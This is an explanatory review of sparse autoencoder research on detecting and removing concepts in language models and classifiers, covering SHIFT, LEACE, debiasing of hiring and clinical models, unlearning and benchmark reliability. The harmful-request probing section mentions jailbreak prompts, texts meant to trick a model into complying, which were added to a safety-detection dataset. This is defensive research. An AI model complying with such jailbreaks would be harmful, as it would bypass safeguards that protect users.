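Tilde Research suppressed the SAE features for regular expressions while the model generated text. They compared this with steering by linear probes and by differences between average activations, both fitted to data they had created. They report that the SAE methods gave the best trade-offs between suppressing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities.

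In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks attributes the result partly to the difficulty of building a dataset that isolates the use of regular expressions. He considers this difficulty practical rather than fundamental, and suspects that an expert in generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAEs. He gives about a 30% chance that the researchers were just unlucky with their data.

A reader asked why one couldn't detect regular expressions in the output and regenerate those passages. One of the researchers replied that they had not considered this baseline and that it would probably do well. If a script can detect regular expressions, it can also label any amount of code, so attribute labels were not really scarce. The researchers lacked examples that differed in little besides whether they contained regular expressions.

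The other case is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and its customer Rakuten. Rakuten wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agent. The researchers could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on synthetic ones. On real messages, probes using SAE features detected more of this information than probes using the activations directly.

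A small language model fine-tuned on the same synthetic data did as well as the SAE probes by a strict measure and better by a lenient one. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues partly because its shift from synthetic to real data was larger. If so, SAE features may help most when labels are plentiful but come from unrealistic text. The SAE also had eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, fewer than in most earlier studies, so it may have split concepts across several features less often.

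### Cheap labels from language models and synthetic pairs

Karvonen and Marks, two of the people most closely involved in testing SHIFT, later chose a method based on attribute labels in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They studied language models that screen job applicants. When the prompt included details such as a company's name and culture, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, despite instructions not to discriminate.

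To find directions for race and gender, they used synthetic descriptions of decisions such as hiring and lending, built from 116 templates written by a language model. Names, pronouns or explicit statements supplied the attribute, so the labels cost nothing. At each layer, they took the difference between two groups' average activations, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to unit length, giving a direction **u**. They then edited every activation **v** at every token:

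$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}-b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The constant $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along **u**, so the edit sets everyone to the same neutral value instead of to zero. In early trials, setting the value to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Nguyen and Tan (2025) similarly found in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* that a Gemma model rejected every candidate in a hiring task when they projected race out of its activations. Replacing the race component with its average kept acceptance rates close to normal.

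The edit by Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on real résumés, and usually to below one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the synthetic data had signalled race more directly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with LEACE or SAE ablation, and they measured gaps in interview rates, not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show which method works best. But it shows that labels from simple synthetic text can be good enough for realistic inputs. This transfer isn't guaranteed, since Nguyen and Tan found that their race representations generalised poorly across prompts.

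Pairs that differ only in the attribute also make each label go further. If the two texts in a pair share a fraction $r$ of their variance, that part cancels when one subtracts one activation from the other. The expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{4\sigma^2d\,(1-r)}{n}$$

With $r=0.9$, 100 paired texts are as informative as 1,000 unpaired ones. In the example with a difference of length 10, pairing raises the squared cosine from 0.52 to 0.92.

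For the biographies, a script can create such pairs by swapping names and gendered words, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues did to test their classifiers. This works even on the ambiguous set, because swapping "she" for "he" in a nurse's biography produces a biography of a male nurse. Someone could fit an eraser to the pairs, or add the swapped biographies to the training data and retrain. Swapping has the same limits as deleting gendered words.

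When a script can't identify an attribute, a language model can often label it. If the model mislabels 10% of people at random, the estimated difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, so about 1.6 times as many labels make up for the errors. Systematic errors are more serious because more labels don't correct them. For example, a model that tends to mislabel male nurses as women would add profession to the estimated gender direction.

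Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to check the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three models differed from 25% of the original labels, while people in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%. The researchers concluded that many of the original labels were wrong, but model errors could explain some of the difference.

People can also label a small sample and train a classifier to predict the attribute for the rest. Jo and colleagues describe SSA, a method that does this and then applies group DRO to the inferred groups. *LEACE* includes a version for cases where it is practical to label every new input too. For a binary attribute, this version subtracts $(z-p)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from each activation, where $p$ is the share of people with $z=1$. This removes the difference between the groups and changes the activations even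 less than ordinary LEACE does.

Labelling 100 biographies by gender probably takes less effort than interpreting the 67 features in the SHIFT experiment. So for a known attribute that people can recognise or insert into text, the label-free method loses its advantage at a few hundred labels or fewer if the signal is strong. A weak signal may require thousands of labels, but scripts and language models can supply them.

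### Where labels remain out of reach

Nobody can label an attribute they don't know about. Delzer and Bender tried to recover group labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier. They couldn't get usable labels for four of their nine datasets, including both in which gender was the unwanted attribute. Some of the successes took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt someone without prior knowledge of the attribute could repeat them.

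SHIFT also has a competitor when no attribute labels are available. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which has the best averages in the first table, uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to reverse the classifier's prediction. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that these judgements provide group labels implicitly, without anyone knowing what the unwanted attribute is.

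CFKD can work even when the attribute and the label coincide perfectly, because the generator creates the missing combinations. Like SHIFT, it relies on a person who understands the task. Delzer and Bender's comparison used a network trained on balanced data instead of a person, so the result doesn't show how well a human expert would do.

When an attribute is private, someone may know what to remove but have no right to collect it. Synthetic text often solves this problem, as it did for Rakuten. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) instead fits erasers to what users write in their profiles. Neither method requires a record of each person's race or gender, but profiles reveal such attributes only indirectly.

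The hardest cases are concepts that nobody can label reliably. Marks gives the example of a model that may only be echoing its user's beliefs. A language model asked to write contrasting pairs may be no better than people at telling the difference, and no experiment has yet shown that reading dictionary features would help.

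## Why some groups report negative results

Since 2024, several groups have compared SAEs with simpler methods, and the SAEs have mostly performed worse. Only two of the five main comparisons test removing something from a model, in one case knowledge about biological weapons and in the other the influence of a patient's race. The other three test whether dictionary features can detect a concept, add it to a model's output or separate two related facts. These three are indirectly relevant to SHIFT because it also needs a dictionary that separates the unwanted attribute from the task.

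### Detecting harmful requests

A much-cited negative result comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes built from SAE features can detect when a user wants to do harm. They expected these probes to work well on data unlike the training data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

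The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They made some prompts harmless while keeping the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test set came from other datasets and included harmless prompts that look toxic, along with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites not used in training. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

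A dense linear probe, which reads the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe that used a single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data, where the researchers had predicted they would do better.

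One suspected cause was that the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text, lacked features for conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well.

Smith and colleagues also report a success. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed such differences before running the final comparison. SHIFT finds spurious features in a similar way, but it ablates them instead of repairing the data. The repair also helped the dense probe, so the final scores understate the SAEs' contribution.

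The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that the probing results alone would not have justified the decision. They also cite negative results from other groups, known faults such as absorption, and the difficulty of finding convincing tasks on which SAEs outperform other methods. They still expect SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

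### Concepts that the dictionary loses or mixes

One explanation is that an SAE discards information the task needs. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. On new prompts like those in training, it scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activation. On the shifted prompts it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. The probe could use every feature in the dictionary, so a poor choice of features can't explain the drop.

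The result suggests, but does not prove, that useful information ended up in the error term. The reconstruction might still contain the right direction, but the probe might have learned a different one from the training prompts. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of the shifted prompts would distinguish the two possibilities.

A dictionary can also keep the information but mix concepts together. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether features separate a city's country from its continent. They ran the model on a sentence about one city, such as Paris, but gave selected features the values they have for another, such as Tokyo. If the selected features represent only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The researchers trained a mask to select the features,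 using 40 cities and 3,200 such swaps.

The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other stays the same. When the country was swapped at layer 1, individual neurons scored 71%, four SAEs scored between 43% and 73%, and directions learned with supervision scored 94%. The best SAE changed the country in 95% of cases but preserved the continent in only 51%. The model still answered 95% of the questions correctly from that SAE's reconstruction, so lost information can't be the main cause of this failure. The supervised result shows that separate directions for the two facts exist, so the SAE failed to isolate them.

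Lost information probably accounts for part of the other SAEs' poor scores. Using the reconstruction from one of them, the model answered only 56% of the country questions correctly. SHIFT avoids this loss by keeping the error term. Countries and continents are also harder to separate than gender and profession, because a city's country almost always determines its continent.

### Features chosen badly

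Even a good dictionary is of little use if someone picks the wrong features from it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how much feature choice matters by testing detection of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, and a language model wrote labelled examples for each concept, 144 of them for training.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
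|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | Labelled examples | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | A description of the concept | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | The description | 0.695 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labels, instead of by its description, closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. In most cases the dictionary apparently contained a good detector, but it wasn't the feature whose description matched the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss abstract concepts. The high score for word counts suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to recognise most of the concepts.

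This is a warning for anyone who would run SHIFT using automatic feature descriptions. In the original experiment, people interpreted the features, and they did not have to find the single best gender detector.

In the DeepMind study, researchers used labels to select the features, but the selection still generalized poorly to new data. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or that the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. They also suggest that accidental patterns may have features as clean as those for the real signal. If so, training a sparse probe won't favor the real signal, because both predict the training labels.

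The human reader in SHIFT is meant to deal with the last of these possibilities. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise better even with a perfect dictionary. He thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to exclude some of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap on a task people care about is still a bad sign, because it implies the SAEs failed to find the right concept.

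Both points have some merit. The sparse probes tested automatic selection, so they provide little evidence about whether a person would have chosen better features. But no choice of features would have recovered the information lost in the reconstruction.

### Zeroing as a way to remove a concept

SHIFT also assumes that setting a feature to zero removes its effect, but Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* that it often doesn't. They tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models, using only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

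One feature, which fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, was active on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. The probability began to fall only when the researchers set the feature to about −10 wherever it was active. At about −20, the model gave more than 99% to one of the wrong answers. The intervention therefore pushed the model towards another answer, whereas one would expect similar probabilities for all the answers if it had removed the knowledge.

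Farrell and colleagues set 10 to 20 features to negative values and suppressed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. Their edit damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than fine-tuning did, but damaged the prediction of ordinary text less. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about unlearning.

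Setting features to negative values would be a poor remedy for a biased classifier. If the feature for "she" pushes the classifier towards "nurse", a negative value would turn "she" into evidence for "professor". Zeroing also works more predictably on a linear probe than on a whole language model, which may reach the same answer in other ways. These differences weaken the evidence against SHIFT from the unlearning experiment, where zeroing failed. The CLIP experiment in which masking gender features also destroyed information about hair colour is closer to SHIFT's task.

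### Removing race from clinical decisions

The most direct negative result on attribute removal comes from Ahsan and Wallace (2025), *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used hospital discharge summaries to find the features of two Gemma models that best predict whether a patient is Black or white. In both models, the most predictive feature fired on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

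They then asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. Before any treatment, nearly all of the invented patients were Black. Ablating the one feature reduced this more than adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Black patients, untreated | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
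| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation did much less on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real clinical notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also showed the models descriptions of patients in pain and asked whether to give medication. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race, and race changed the answers in all five combinations of task and model.

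This time they ablated seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, choosing them by their descriptions and checking them by hand. In three of the five combinations, the difference between the two versions did not change. The largest improvement was for uterine fibroids, where describing the patient as Black instead of white raised the odds of "yes" by about 67% before ablation and about 58% after. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five combinations but overcorrected in the fifth, which concerned cocaine.

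Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. Another possible explanation is that the SAEs were in the middle layer, and by then the model may already have used the word "African-American" to change other parts of the activations. Ablating features in five layers at once did not help, but the earliest of these was also the middle layer. In the nurse-and-professor experiment on Pythia, much of the repair came from features in the embeddings, before any layer had processed the words.

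The paired notes also have a trivial solution, because deleting the stated race makes the two versions identical. Deletion would not be enough for ordinary records, because the single best feature predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, even though only 4.3% of the discharge summaries mentioned race.

The study does not test a linear eraser such as LEACE, so it can't show whether ablation failed because of the dictionary or because any edit from the middle layer onwards comes too late. It does show that a few features with convincing descriptions can account for very little of an attribute's influence.

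### Labels and strong baselines

In most of these comparisons, the winning method had labels for the exact concept in question. The dense probe had thousands of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, and the supervised directions for countries and continents came from examples of the desired changes. With enough such labels, a dictionary adds little, which agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on 113 datasets.

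Prompting also beat SAEs, and it used no labelled examples, so labels don't fully explain why SAEs did worse. It detected concepts almost as well as the best supervised method in *AXBENCH*, and it reduced racial bias on more of the clinical tasks than ablation did.

Prompting had an even larger lead at steering, which means making a model's answers include a given concept. Wu and colleagues report average scores of 0.894 for prompting and 0.165 for SAEs, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency, relevance and the presence of the concept. Using labels to choose the SAE feature improved detection but not steering, where the score was 0.157. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, scored only 0.098. Steering adds a concept instead of removing one, so these figures are weak evidence about attribute removal. But they show that a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one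 to intervene on, whether it comes from a supervised probe or an SAE dictionary.

Some of the earlier positive results looked better than they were because the baselines were weak. Deleting gendered words matched SHIFT on the biographies, and a regular-expression script would probably have done well on the fuzz-testing task. Marks adds that semantic search was a good baseline in a model-auditing exercise. In his view, even a linear probe is not an interpretability method if it is used only as a classifier, so losing to one counts against interpretability as a whole and not only against SAEs.

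### Doubts about the benchmarks in 2026

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, questioned the tests used to evaluate ablation. He examined the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, which measures how well ablation repairs a biased classifier. He trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, and constructed a perfect dictionary from the true features for comparison.

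With ten features ablated, the score tended to be higher for SAEs that had recovered the true features better (a rank correlation of 0.65), but it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features ablated, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the score with ten features ablated fell during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score.

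One likely reason for the negative results is that the test always ablates a fixed number of features. If that number is ten, a perfect dictionary may need only one ablation to remove an attribute, and the other nine can only do harm. A worse dictionary that spreads the attribute over ten features would benefit from all ten. If this is the reason, the score underrates good dictionaries, but the problem would not affect SHIFT, where a person decides which features to ablate.

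The audit casts doubt on some of the evidence in the section on choosing features with labels, namely the rankings of SAE designs in *SAEBench* and the finding that larger dictionaries do worse at removing attributes. It does not overturn the negative comparisons in this section, because none of them uses the SCR score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* questions other common tests by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), probing (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). The researchers describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

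However, "close to random" is a loose restriction. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, so the restricted SAEs could learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one SAE design's fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version.

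Even so, the result matters to anyone who interprets features, because a dictionary can produce features with clear descriptions without finding the directions the model uses. The clinical experiment is consistent with this, since ablating features that clearly seemed to concern race changed little.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing the negative studies, in which researchers try to detect, add or remove a concept they already have in mind, from the successful ones, in which the goal is to find the concept. In one successful study, researchers used an SAE to look for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a headline. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models.

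One argument for the defence is that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the original should do at least as well given enough labels. The other is that a flawed feature does less harm in discovery than in detection or steering, where it directly lowers performance. In discovery, a researcher who has named a concept can label data for it directly and check the hypothesis without the SAE.

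The distinction fits much of the evidence. All five comparisons begin with a known concept, and two of the studies contain both outcomes. The DeepMind team's features exposed a fault in the data, but probes built on them performed worse. In the healthcare study, a single feature revealed a troubling association between race and belligerence. Strengthening that feature raised the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, while the models' written explanations never mentioned race. Removing the association from realistic decisions was much harder.

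But the distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain all the results. Race was a known concept in both parts of the healthcare study, yet ablation worked better than prompting in one part and worse in the other. Peng and colleagues themselves acknowledge a growing number of positive results on known concepts, such as removing concepts from image generators. Methods other than SAEs can also discover unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a spurious punctuation cue by running an ordinary probe over general text.

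SHIFT involves both kinds of task. Reading the features that affect a classifier is discovery, while zeroing them is acting on a concept the reader has now identified. The defence therefore supports only the first step. Once someone has recognised gender among the features, Peng and colleagues' argument is a reason to label the data for gender and continue without the SAE.

That argument does not apply to the cases Marks cares most about, where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolate it. Naming the attribute does not give them labels, so the ablation step still has a purpose. The negative studies hardly test such cases, because their researchers could obtain or create examples with and without the concept.

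The healthcare study comes closest to an even comparison, since neither the instruction nor the final choice of features relied on labelled examples from the clinical tasks, and the instruction usually did better. But an instruction works only on a model that can follow it, so it can't be used to make the nurse-and-professor classifier, a linear probe, ignore gender.
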